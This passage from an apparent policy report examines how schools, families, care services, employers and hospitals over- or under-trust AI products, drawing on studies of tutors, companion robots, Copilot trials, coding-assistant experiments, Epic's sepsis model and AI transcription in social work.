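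Los Angeles has since become much more cautious. Its school board voted in April 2026 to limit screen time, and in September the district announced a moratorium on generative AI, partly to comply with that policy (LA Local, *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?*, 2026). District leaders are re-evaluating how schools use AI (Dale, *How will LAUSD students use AI?*, 2026). There may be good reasons for the pause, but AllHere's collapse is not evidence about whether another company's tutor can teach fractions. If the affair makes people in Los Angeles doubt all such tools equally, their distrust will be as unsupported as the district's earlier trust.

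### The San Diego grading tool

San Diego school board members did not know they had bought an AI tool that suggests grades for pupils' writing. The district acquired it in summer 2023 as part of a broader contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin. The board approved that contract unanimously and without discussion, along with more than 70 other items. The Markup reports that this came out in 2024, after teacher Jen Roberts said the tool saved her time and reduced burnout but sometimes gave pupils the wrong grade.

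The board had no belief about the grader, so it neither overtrusted nor undertrusted it. Better trials of AI grading would not have helped, since no one on the board would have known to look for them. Alix Gallagher of Stanford's Policy Analysis for California Education center thought other boards would very likely find AI in their contracts in the same way. The market has since moved further in that direction. EdReports found publishers adding AI features to core programmes that districts already used. The San Diego district promised to tell its board more about such contracts.

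Roberts, at least, could see the essays and correct the grades. If a less attentive teacher had accepted a wrong grade, the pupil might never have learned that an AI had suggested it.

### Should schools wait for proof?

Schools can make a serious case for buying an AI product before anyone has proved that it works. Trials are slow and AI changes quickly, so a district that waits for a trial of the exact product on sale will probably never get one. The Turkish teachers used GPT-4o in spring 2025, and the draft study came out more than a year later, when much better models were available.

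Nearly two-thirds of the American teenagers in the Pew survey already used chatbots, so a school that buys no AI will still have pupils who use it. Leaving pupils to choose their own chatbots may be worse than buying a mediocre product. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county where, by June 2025, around 80% were using chatbots they had chosen themselves. After six months of use, homework scores had risen by 18% and the time spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores in monthly exams, which pupils sat without AI, had fallen by 20%.

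The harm came mainly from the roughly four in five users who seemed to have the AI do their homework. Users who spent as much time on homework as non-users got similar exam results. However, the study was not a randomised trial. It relied on pupils' own reports of when they started using AI and compared them with the minority who never did, whose results might have changed differently anyway. The 20% drop is also very large, about 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average scores, so its exact size is somewhat doubtful, but its direction fits the trial in Türkiye.

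If that is what pupils do by themselves, a school tutor that makes them think could be an improvement, and GPT Tutor's results support this. But it will only help if pupils use it instead of the chatbot on their phone, which gives them the answer straight away. The pupils who ignored Khanmigo after most of their mistakes give little reason to expect that. Schools could also respond without buying anything, for example by giving homework less weight in grades and classwork more.

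The finding that pupils learn less when an AI does their work is less dated than it seems, because it is about pupils, and a better model can do more of the work. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that American undergraduates scored higher on a test after studying with AI and still did somewhat better a week later. The gains lasted for students who used it as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The students chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of this difference. Habits can also change. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025.

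If a product works, pupils miss out while their school waits for stronger evidence. Walker and colleagues found that sixth-graders in Tennessee whose schools used Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing tool, scored about eight points higher on the state test than similar pupils without it. Another study found a difference of 10.5 points on a Texas reading test but no significant difference on a different test. Neither study assigned pupils at random. Still, one Tennessee district, Sumner County, kept the tool after a small pilot, which it could not have done if it required a randomised trial before buying anything.

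The case for buying early is strongest when the district can leave the contract cheaply and a competent teacher checks what the AI produces. It is weaker for a tutor that pupils will use alone, and weakest for a long, district-wide contract with a young company. Even when a teacher checks the output, pupils may not learn more. When teaching assistants at an American university got AI suggestions, they gave nearly twice as much feedback and their students' revised essays scored higher, but the students did no better on a later test.

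No one seems to have compared what districts expected from an AI product with what their pupils learned, so nobody knows how often schools trust these products too much or too little. The evidence buyers see is usually favorable to the product, so trusting too much is probably the more common mistake among districts that buy.

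## What do families and care services misjudge when they choose AI for older people?

Families choosing AI for an ageing parent can usually ask her what she wants, which is harder with a small child, but they don't always ask. They can misjudge the device, for example by believing an inflated figure for how much it reduces loneliness. They can also misjudge what she understands or cares about, as when a son knows exactly how well a camera works but doesn't realize how much his mother would hate it.

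### Ten mothers and their children

Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed 18 American women who received home-delivered meals, and 10 of their adult children. The women lived alone, were 77 on average and had several chronic illnesses. Mothers and children were interviewed separately about a location tracker, sensors that record activity around the home, and a web camera that runs all day. After hearing a description of each device, they explained it in their own words. To count as understanding it, they had to say what information the device collects, who receives that information and how the recipient sees it.

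Every woman understood all three devices, but all ten children thought their mother wouldn't understand even the basic function, and seven didn't think it was important for her to understand fully. One daughter, imagining a camera in her mother's apartment, said "the less, the better", because the details would make it seem too imposing.

The children may have been picturing a hurried explanation or the manual in the box. The interviewer's descriptions had been piloted several times, and the women could ask questions. If so, the children were partly right that a manual wouldn't be enough, but they underestimated how well their mothers could understand a device with a good explanation. That error is fairly easy to fix, since a family can explain the device properly and ask the mother to explain it back.

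Mothers and children also differed in whether they would consider using each device, now or later.

| Device | Mothers open to it | Adult children open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracker | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web camera | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed about a technology, the child was in favour and the mother against. Both described privacy as being alone, not feeling watched and not having other people know their business. But the three children who were already considering a camera all said it would not affect their mother's privacy, while their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy. Another mother compared sensors to the Gestapo, but her daughter expected her to cooperate and not mind any of it.

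Some of the mothers' reasons would have been hard for their children to guess. One feared that a camera would catch her taking forbidden food from the refrigerator. Most had some concern that monitoring could intrude on a romantic relationship, and one woman who opposed the sensors told the interviewer at the end that she was in love.

Nine of the ten adult children were confident that they could persuade their mother to accept a device. Nobody tested this, but they may be right, because a woman who depends on her daughter may well give in. If so, a mother's agreement is poor evidence that she wants the device, and so is a lack of complaints once it is installed.

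The study is too small to show how common such disagreements are. It included only women, and the meals charity invited only those who showed no signs of cognitive decline, so children of people with dementia may have better reason for doubt. None of the participants had used the devices, which all predate language models. A talking companion is probably easier to like than a camera but harder to explain. Even an engineer might struggle to say what a chatbot could infer about a mother from a year of conversation, whereas she can say for herself what a camera sees.

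### Does dementia change this?

A 2011 study by Reamy and colleagues, which Berridge and Wetle cite, compared how much 266 people with mild to moderate dementia valued autonomy, control, family, safety and not being a burden with how much their family carers thought they did. Carers consistently underestimated how much all five mattered to the person, even safety, so they weren't simply projecting their own worries about falls. The gaps were associated mainly with carers' beliefs about the person's involvement in decisions.

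A newer, smaller study is more encouraging. Lee, Kim and Huo (2025), in *Spousal Discrepancy in Perceived Importance of Care Needs Among Couples*, surveyed 65 couples in which one partner had early Alzheimer's disease. Carers underrated how much physical needs mattered to their partners but largely agreed with them about psychological and social needs. Carers who knew more about dementia were not generally closer to their partner's view, so a guide to the illness may not tell a daughter much about what her mother wants. A spouse also sees far more of the person than a daughter in another town does, and neither study covered technology.

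When a carer and an older person disagree, the carer may be right. *Dyadic influences on awareness of condition in people with dementia* compared the answers of 916 people with dementia with those of the partners they lived with, and found that most partners reported more difficulties than the person did. Researchers commonly use that difference to measure how aware people are of their condition. A man who says he never gets lost may have forgotten the times he did. His wife may know better than he does whether he needs to be tracked, though he remains the best authority on whether he would mind it.

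An older person can need help judging whether a device works and still be the expert on whether they want to live with it. A family that assumes a diagnosis makes the person unable to judge either will probably choose a device that works but that the person resents.

### Did a robot cut loneliness by 95%?

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop robot that looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen. It starts conversations unprompted, suggests exercises and reminds people to take their medicine. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the price as $250 upfront and at least $40 a month, though some public programmes provide it free. New York announced in May 2022 that it would give away more than 800 robots, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors, but ElliQ isn't one-size-fits-all* (2023).

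In August 2023, the state's Office for the Aging and the company announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" in a press release (NYSOFA, 2023). The following month, Fortune (2023) reported that 95% of users had said they were less lonely. This is a much weaker claim, because every user could report being less lonely even if each person's loneliness had fallen only very slightly.

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), which the company's co-founder co-wrote, explains where the number came from. The New York sample was 107 people who had had the robot for at least 30 days. Some of them had also answered a wider survey of several programmes, which the company had reported in a blog post, *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023).

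| Source | Who answered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| NYSOFA | 107 users in New York | Loneliness fell by 95% |
| Fortune | Users in New York | 95% of users said they were less lonely |
| Andruszkiewicz | 173 of 278 users in several programmes | ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9% |
| Broadbent and colleagues | The same 173 users | 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them |

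The last two rows differ by 16 points although they describe the same people, probably because the company also counted milder answers. In the same survey, including people who answered "somewhat better" raises the share who said their quality of life had improved from 74% to 90%.

Nobody compared these users with similar people who had no robot. The surveys left out anyone who had given up on the robot within a month, and people who answered the wider survey had used it on more days than those who didn't. If none of the 105 people who didn't answer felt less lonely, the 80% would fall to about 50% of everyone asked. The true figure is probably between the two. The robot also asked the survey questions itself, and users who think of it as a friend may find it awkward to tell it that it hasn't helped.

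New York's acting director for the aging, Greg Olsen, told Fortune that the companion robot ElliQ had proven uniquely effective. To know that, the agency would have to compare it with its other services for lonely people, such as friendly visitors and animatronic pets. WAMC reported that the average user interacted with ElliQ 37 times a day, but the robot starts many of the conversations, so the figure doesn't measure how often people wanted company. Anthony Niemiec, 88, has had one for about four years and values it, but he told Fortune that he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone.

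Better evidence on ElliQ has been slow to arrive. Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* is the registry entry for a randomised trial in which one group got the robot eight weeks before the other. The entry lists the trial as completed with 54 of the planned 100 people and shows no results. Participants had to speak clearly enough for an app like Siri to understand them, so even a good result would be weak evidence about people with slurred speech. The University of Texas Medical Branch was still recruiting older adults for its own study of the robot in October 2026 (UTMB, 2026).

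Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for ElliQ in 2026, though long-term datasets on older people's use of AI tools do not yet exist (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026, *Building a companion*). The state may have good reasons to pay for a robot that many users like. But a care manager who took the 95% figure literally would expect loneliness almost to disappear, and nothing in the surveys supports that.

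### What have controlled trials found?

A randomised trial from Japan gives a better idea of how large the benefit might be. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone. About half had a small talking robot called BOCCO emo at home for four weeks, and the others had nothing. Among the 68 who finished, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it on a scale from 20 to 80, a difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9).

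The robot group's average score fell from 41 to 37. A 95% reduction, counted from the bottom of the scale, would have taken it to about 21. When planning the trial, Murayama and Takase had assumed that a difference of 7 points would be meaningful, so their result is real but modest. Psychological well-being also improved somewhat. A recently widowed 77-year-old woman found the daily conversations encouraging.

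In the trial, trained human operators wrote the robot's personal replies, working in shifts around the clock. The robot automatically delivered only quizzes, reminders and similar messages. The trial therefore tested people speaking through a robot, and a product that uses a language model could do better or worse. A buyer who read only that "social robots can reduce loneliness" might easily miss this.

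Studies of products that do use AI have had mixed results. The review *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (2025) found significant reductions in loneliness in six of nine studies, particularly those with social robots. A later review, *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026), describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness fell in the group with an AI care robot compared with the group without one. Loneliness also fell among 120 people who used an AI voice chatbot for three months. But changes among users of a Korean robot called Hyodol were not statistically significant. In an experiment with 110 users of a chatbot meant to help prevent dementia, those who felt more strongly that the chatbot was socially present were not significantly less isolated.

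The press release exaggerated, but a lonely woman who can't easily leave home may still gain something from a talking robot. A son who refuses to consider one because it is only a machine may be trusting it too little. But he should expect it to ease her loneliness slightly at best, and he should keep visiting.

### Does a better conversation make a better companion?

Robots that run on language models talk more flexibly than older robots. Satake and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, tried one in focus groups with 17 older people in London and in week-long home trials with 8 outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. Participants saw its value for lonely people, but they complained about slow replies and badly timed turns, found its conversation limited in depth, and worried about privacy and about robots replacing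 human contact. The researchers studied whether people would accept such a robot but did not test whether it made them less lonely.

The scoping review describes a follow-up in which a version of the robot running on GPT-4o answered faster and seemed more natural and easier to use, but people's ratings of its companionship hardly changed. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones converse better still. A daughter who tries a robot that uses one in a shop will probably notice how smoothly it talks, but if the follow-up is any guide, she will learn little from that about whether her mother will feel less alone.

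Longer use raises a similar problem. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) followed five women aged 85 to 90 who had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Their scores on standard psychological scales did not consistently improve, but they enjoyed talking to the robot and four wanted to keep it. With five people and no comparison group, the scales could have missed a real benefit. The robot may also have been good company and changed nothing else, which many families would consider worth paying for.

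### Who should get one?

Care services also have to decide which people a robot suits. In Dutchess County, New York, the local Office for the Aging asked about loneliness, consulted any caregivers and excluded people with Alzheimer's disease or other dementias, according to WAMC. The exclusion is a reasonable precaution with a product designed for other people. But the five women in the case series all had cognitive or psychiatric problems, and they operated their robot daily with only occasional help. They were a small, selected group, and mild impairment is not dementia, so their cases don't prove the rule wrong, but they suggest that a service could turn away some people who would manage well.

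The loneliest people may not be the best candidates for a companion robot. Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. But Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at the Feinstein Institutes in New York, told WAMC that giving a non-human companion to someone extremely lonely could harm their social life, because very lonely people are already less inclined to talk to others.

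Martha Lipham's experience is an example of what Marziliano fears. Lipham, a wheelchair user in a senior living complex in Elmira, was enrolled in the programme by a volunteer who visited her. She came to love the robot, preferred it to the people she played bingo with, and skipped a bingo night to stay in and talk to it. Her case, like that of the imagined widow who came to prefer her robot to the lunch club, could count as a success or a failure, depending on whose goals one uses.

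Lipham's case doesn't show that robots generally make people withdraw. In the wider ElliQ survey, 56% agreed or strongly agreed that it helped them connect with other people. The Japanese trial found practically no change in contact with friends and relatives, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain or loss of nearly eight contacts a month, from an average of about 37. A family can get a better answer about their own relative by counting how often she goes out before the robot arrives and again two months later.

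### Calls and messages that the child has arranged

A child can also arrange for an AI to phone a parent regularly and report back, which changes what both of them need to know. The child relies on the AI to pass on anything important, but a cheerful summary may mean only that the parent said "I'm fine", as she would to anyone. The trials of robots and chatbots don't establish how well such calls work, because their participants had themselves agreed to take part and knew what they were using.

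The parent needs to know that the caller is an AI and that somebody will read or hear about what she says. Berridge and Wetle's three questions are a good way to check whether she understands this. If she can't say what the calls collect, who receives it and how, she has not really agreed to the calls, even if she always picks up. If she thinks she is chatting in private, she might mention a fall she has decided not to tell her daughter about.

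Berlinger and colleagues analyse the rules that the maker of the ElliQ robot has published. The robot must never pass itself off as human, and the company may share data only with the user's explicit and specific permission. If a caregiver suggests a goal, such as more exercise, ElliQ must get the user's agreement before promoting it. These rules are sensible for a phone service too. But two of the paper's authors work for the company, and the paper doesn't check whether the product follows the rules. In the ElliQ surveys, users consented to share data with researchers through the privacy policy and terms of service, which few people of any age read closely.

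Older people may accept a good deal of monitoring if they can control it. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 825 Americans, 496 of them over 64, about location tracking, audio that could detect changes in brain health, and a video-calling robot that moves around the home. Respondents were fairly comfortable with these technologies if they had some control over them. Most rated all five of the control options in the survey as very or extremely important, but such options are not standard in these products.

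These respondents were an online group, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than the women who received meal deliveries. Still, the survey suggests that some of the mothers' objections were to having no say. A child who treats a refusal as final or as stubbornness could miss this, and miss that an off switch might change the answer.

### What does a fall detector's accuracy mean at home?

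Families can misjudge fall detectors, even though these seem easier to judge than companions because a person either fell or didn't. A single advertised accuracy figure may not show how many of a parent's real falls the detector will catch or how often it will raise a false alarm. Real falls are rare and hard to record, so developers often have volunteers fall on purpose, usually people younger and healthier than the customers. These falls may differ from those of an 85-year-old, who may slide slowly off a bed or fall in the shower while her watch is on the bedside table.

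Suppose, with invented numbers, that a son chooses a watch for his mother that detects 95% of staged falls. It detects 80% of her real falls while she is wearing it, but she is wearing it for only half of them, so it catches 40%. If he expects 95%, he has read the test correctly but overestimates how many of her falls the watch will catch by 55 points, all of it a user gap. He could probably get more of her falls detected by finding something she will wear in the shower than by buying a watch with a slightly better algorithm.

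Motion sensors that learn a person's routine are harder to evaluate. If nobody has opened the refrigerator by noon, the mother may be ill or out to lunch, and the system has to infer which. Berridge and colleagues list ambiguous data among the risks for carers, who may not know when they should step in. False alarms matter more than most buyers expect because real emergencies are rare.

A week's trial may not show how the parent will feel about being monitored later. Berridge and Wetle cite a study in which many older people accepted monitoring at home, but 60% had concerns about privacy or security, and these concerns grew after a year of use.

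Even an accurate device can leave someone worse off. Berridge and colleagues cite an ethnography of people with dementia and their carers, in which sensors and fall detectors led carers to restrict the person's movements, take away privileges and visit less. The devices made carers worry about ordinary movement around the home and gave them a reason to stay away. A family could avoid some of this by agreeing with the parent, before anyone installs the sensor, what will happen when it goes off and how often they will still visit.

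## What do employers misjudge when they choose AI for staff?

An employer choosing an AI assistant has some advantages over a family choosing a fall detector. Staff use the assistant during working hours and can describe what it does for them, and much of their work produces something a manager could time or mark. But much of the evidence on AI at work comes from asking people how much time it saves them, and their estimates can be badly wrong.

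### Do managers expect more than workers do?

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They also asked about 3,000 American employees the same questions.

| | American executives | American employees |
|---|---|---|
| Own use of AI per week | 1.7 hours | 1.8 hours |
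| Expected effect on productivity over three years | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Expected effect on employment over three years | −1.2% | +0.5% |

Executives expected more from AI in the future than employees did, but thought it had achieved less so far. About nine in ten of the American executives saw no effect on productivity over the past three years. Part of the difference may arise because productivity was defined as sales per worker. An employee who writes reports faster may feel more productive even if the company sells no more, and an executive is more likely to know the sales figures. The two groups also mostly worked for different firms. Nobody will know whose forecast was better until about the end of 2028.

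Executives don't agree with one another either. The American executives in that survey put AI's effect on productivity at under 0.3% over three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* draws on a second survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, and its *AI Survey Appendix* gives an average gain of 1.8% for 2025 alone. The questions differed, since the second survey asked about gains from investment in AI, but a sixfold difference suggests that many executives are guessing.

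*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 85% of supervisors who used generative AI said it had made them more productive, compared with 75% of other users. The supervisors were describing their own work, which may include more of the emails and summaries that AI handles well. A supervisor who assumes AI helps the team just as much will probably slightly overestimate the benefit.

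Commercial polls give conflicting evidence on whether employers overestimate or underestimate how much staff use AI. *UK leaders overestimate everyday use of AI at work* (Salivio, 2026) reports a poll by the training company Multiverse in which 59% of British leaders said AI had become part of everyday work, while 42% of employees said they used it daily. But AI can be part of everyday work at a firm where many people don't use it every day. In a survey covered in heise online's *AI tools at work*, 34% of employees expected AI to help with at least 30% of their work within a year, while managers expected this for only 16% of their workforce. Over five years, managers expected more than employees did.

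So managers tend to be more optimistic than staff about what AI will do, and may underestimate what staff already do with it. But none of these surveys measured any work, so they can't show which group is wrong.

### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that measured developers' work. It was run for METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task, and when allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

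The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The developers were judging their own use of the tool on their own projects, so there was no user gap, and the whole 39-minute error was an error of judgement. If an employer had asked them whether to buy licences, their advice would have been sincere and informed by expertise, but wrong. Asking outsiders might not have helped. In a comment reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, one of the trial's researchers says that expert forecasters were also far too optimistic, even when they knew how much experience the developers had.

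The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Time needed with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

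METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others.

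A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, suggests that developers still had some idea of where AI would help. AI shortened tasks by about 6% overall, but by about 12% where developers had predicted a substantial saving. An employer could therefore reasonably ask developers which tasks to try AI on, even if they can't say how much time it will save.

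Coding tools have improved a great deal since the 2025 result. An employer who cancelled licences because of it and hasn't checked again probably trusts the tools too little. But people may be no better at judging how much time the tools save them.

Even a developer who judges their own time correctly can miss the extra work the tool creates for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Teams didn't necessarily lose time overall, because a fast rise from a low level may still add less work than the gains save. But an employer who asks only the people writing the code won't hear about the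 extra hours spent reviewing it.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

Between September and December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a working year.

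In a survey, 7,115 officials estimated how much time they saved each day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Nobody timed them, and there was no comparison group. The analysts averaged the answers, using the middle of each range and counting the top one as 60 minutes.

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, compares survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence. It estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, after adjusting for people's jobs and how keen they were on AI. The comparison and adjustments make the estimate more reliable, but it still relies on people's own estimates of their time, and the department had no measurements from before the trial.

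Only the Department for Business and Trade watched people work. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it first collected diaries from 300 licence holders, who recorded how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. It then counted time as lost if someone hadn't used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because Copilot was there. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss.

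The department then gave short tasks to six people with Copilot and five without. An observer timed them, and an analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
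| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The diaries had shown a time saving for data analysis, but the people with Copilot were slower at it and less accurate. They made slides much faster, but the slides were full of mistakes. Only eleven people took part, so differences in skill could explain much of this. The department treats the results only as a supplement to its other findings.

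The same results also show the risk of trusting AI too little. Copilot users summarised reports better and in less than a third of the time. A manager who tried the assistant on a spreadsheet, saw it fail and cancelled the licences would have lost that benefit. Some staff also held back because they were unsure of the rules. One admitted to being "probably more hesitant to use it than I should have been".

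The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made anyone more productive, although it had collected little data on that. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. Some users spent the time on work they considered more valuable, and others on training or a walk at lunchtime. This is an outcome gap, at least for a government that hoped to save money.

Buying Copilot may have been sensible even if the reported saving of 26 minutes a day is far too high. Verdict gives the list price as £277.20 per person a year and puts the value of the reported savings at roughly ten times the cost. At that rate, saving about three minutes a day would pay for the licence. But Verdict also points out that the government can't spend these savings, since it pays the same salaries either way. The calculation also leaves out the cost of a wrong figure in a spreadsheet that nobody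 checks.

In a separate government trial, which tested AI coding assistants, users reported saving 56 minutes a day. According to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, the trial's report warned that optimism might have led them to overestimate the saving. METR's first trial gives good reason to take that warning seriously.

### The sepsis alarm

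Hospitals can check an AI against objective records, but many relied on a poor AI for years. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each hour of delay in treating it raises the risk of death. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually rate such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested the model independently and found 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that, in the same test, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right.

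| Version | Epic's own figures | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in 2021; 0.65 when pooled across several studies |
| 2 (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems |

The pooled figure comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The same review found a smaller gap for another Epic model, which predicts whether patients will have to return to hospital. It found 0.70, and Epic had reported 0.73.

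In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons why the first version performed poorly. One is that it used antibiotics to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's prediction partly reflected the doctor's suspicion. The model also didn't transfer well between hospitals. For a hospital that relied on Epic's figures, much of the error was therefore probably a user gap, which a test on its own patients could have revealed.

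Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four and scored above the top of Epic's own range at two. A hospital that turned down the second version because the first had failed would have trusted it too little.

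The model still raises many false alarms, as even a good model would, because sepsis is rare. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts. The researchers left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients became ill within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The study measured how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether fewer patients died.

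According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Wong and colleagues don't explain why. Replacing it takes work, and a hospital that never tested the old model on its own patients may not know what it would gain by switching.

Many hospitals don't run such tests. In a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, but only 61% of those tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. A small, poor hospital may therefore differ more from the places where a vendor tested its model, and be less likely to find out whether the model works on its own patients. Checks became somewhat more common in 2024, when 71%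 of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier.

### Notes that a social worker has to answer for

When AI transcription makes a mistake in social work, the family is often the most affected, though it neither chose the tool nor uses it. A council buys a tool that records a social worker's conversation with a family and drafts the notes. The social worker checks the draft and puts it on file, and later decisions about the family's care may rest on it.

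By early 2026, 85 British local authorities were using such tools for social care, according to CARE (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* quotes Keir Starmer, then prime minister, as claiming that AI could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork.

The institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, published its own research in February 2026. It interviewed 39 social workers who had used AI transcription tools at 17 councils in England and Scotland, as well as senior staff who bought or evaluated the tools. Almost all the social workers reported meaningful benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. They saved time on administration, and some also had better relationships with the people they worked with and a better work-life balance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers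 fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). A council that refused the tools would probably miss out on some of these benefits. But all the social workers interviewed had used the tools, so the study provides little evidence about those who had decided not to.

The councils mostly measured efficiency and paid less attention to the effect on people receiving care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute called their approach to evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch". Counting the hours saved doesn't show whether the notes are right, and it can make a careless user look better than a careful one, because checking a draft takes time.

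Some of the mistakes were serious. CARE reports that official records have included false warnings that a person was thinking of suicide. Such a warning could lead a social worker to intervene in a family without cause, and an omission could leave a child in danger. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that social workers also disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them.

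Information for Practice reports that social workers remained fully accountable for what the AI tools wrote, although they had received little training or guidance. Whatever its legal duties, the council has little reason to find out how often the tool is wrong, because it can treat a false statement in a file as one social worker's failure to check rather than as a fault in something it bought. Imogen Parker (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that unchecked output could have serious consequences.

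The interviews can't show how often mistakes reach the files. To learn that, a council would have to compare a sample of notes with the recordings, and ask some of the families whether the notes are true.

### What changes once the licences are paid for?

A manager who has bought a thousand licences, or a minister who has promised savings, would like to hear that the purchase was worth it. The UK government said Copilot saved nearly two working weeks per person each year, and linked this result to its drive to save £45 billion. Users estimated the savings themselves, as the report behind the announcement clearly states, but someone who reads only the headline would think they had been measured.

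Users can have a stake in the answer too. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed its Copilot users in February 2025, when their licences were due to run out at the end of March. It asked how much time they saved and whether they wanted to keep the licence, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. This could have affected the result even if they answered honestly, because someone who likes a tool and hopes to keep it may well remember the time it saved better than the time it wasted.

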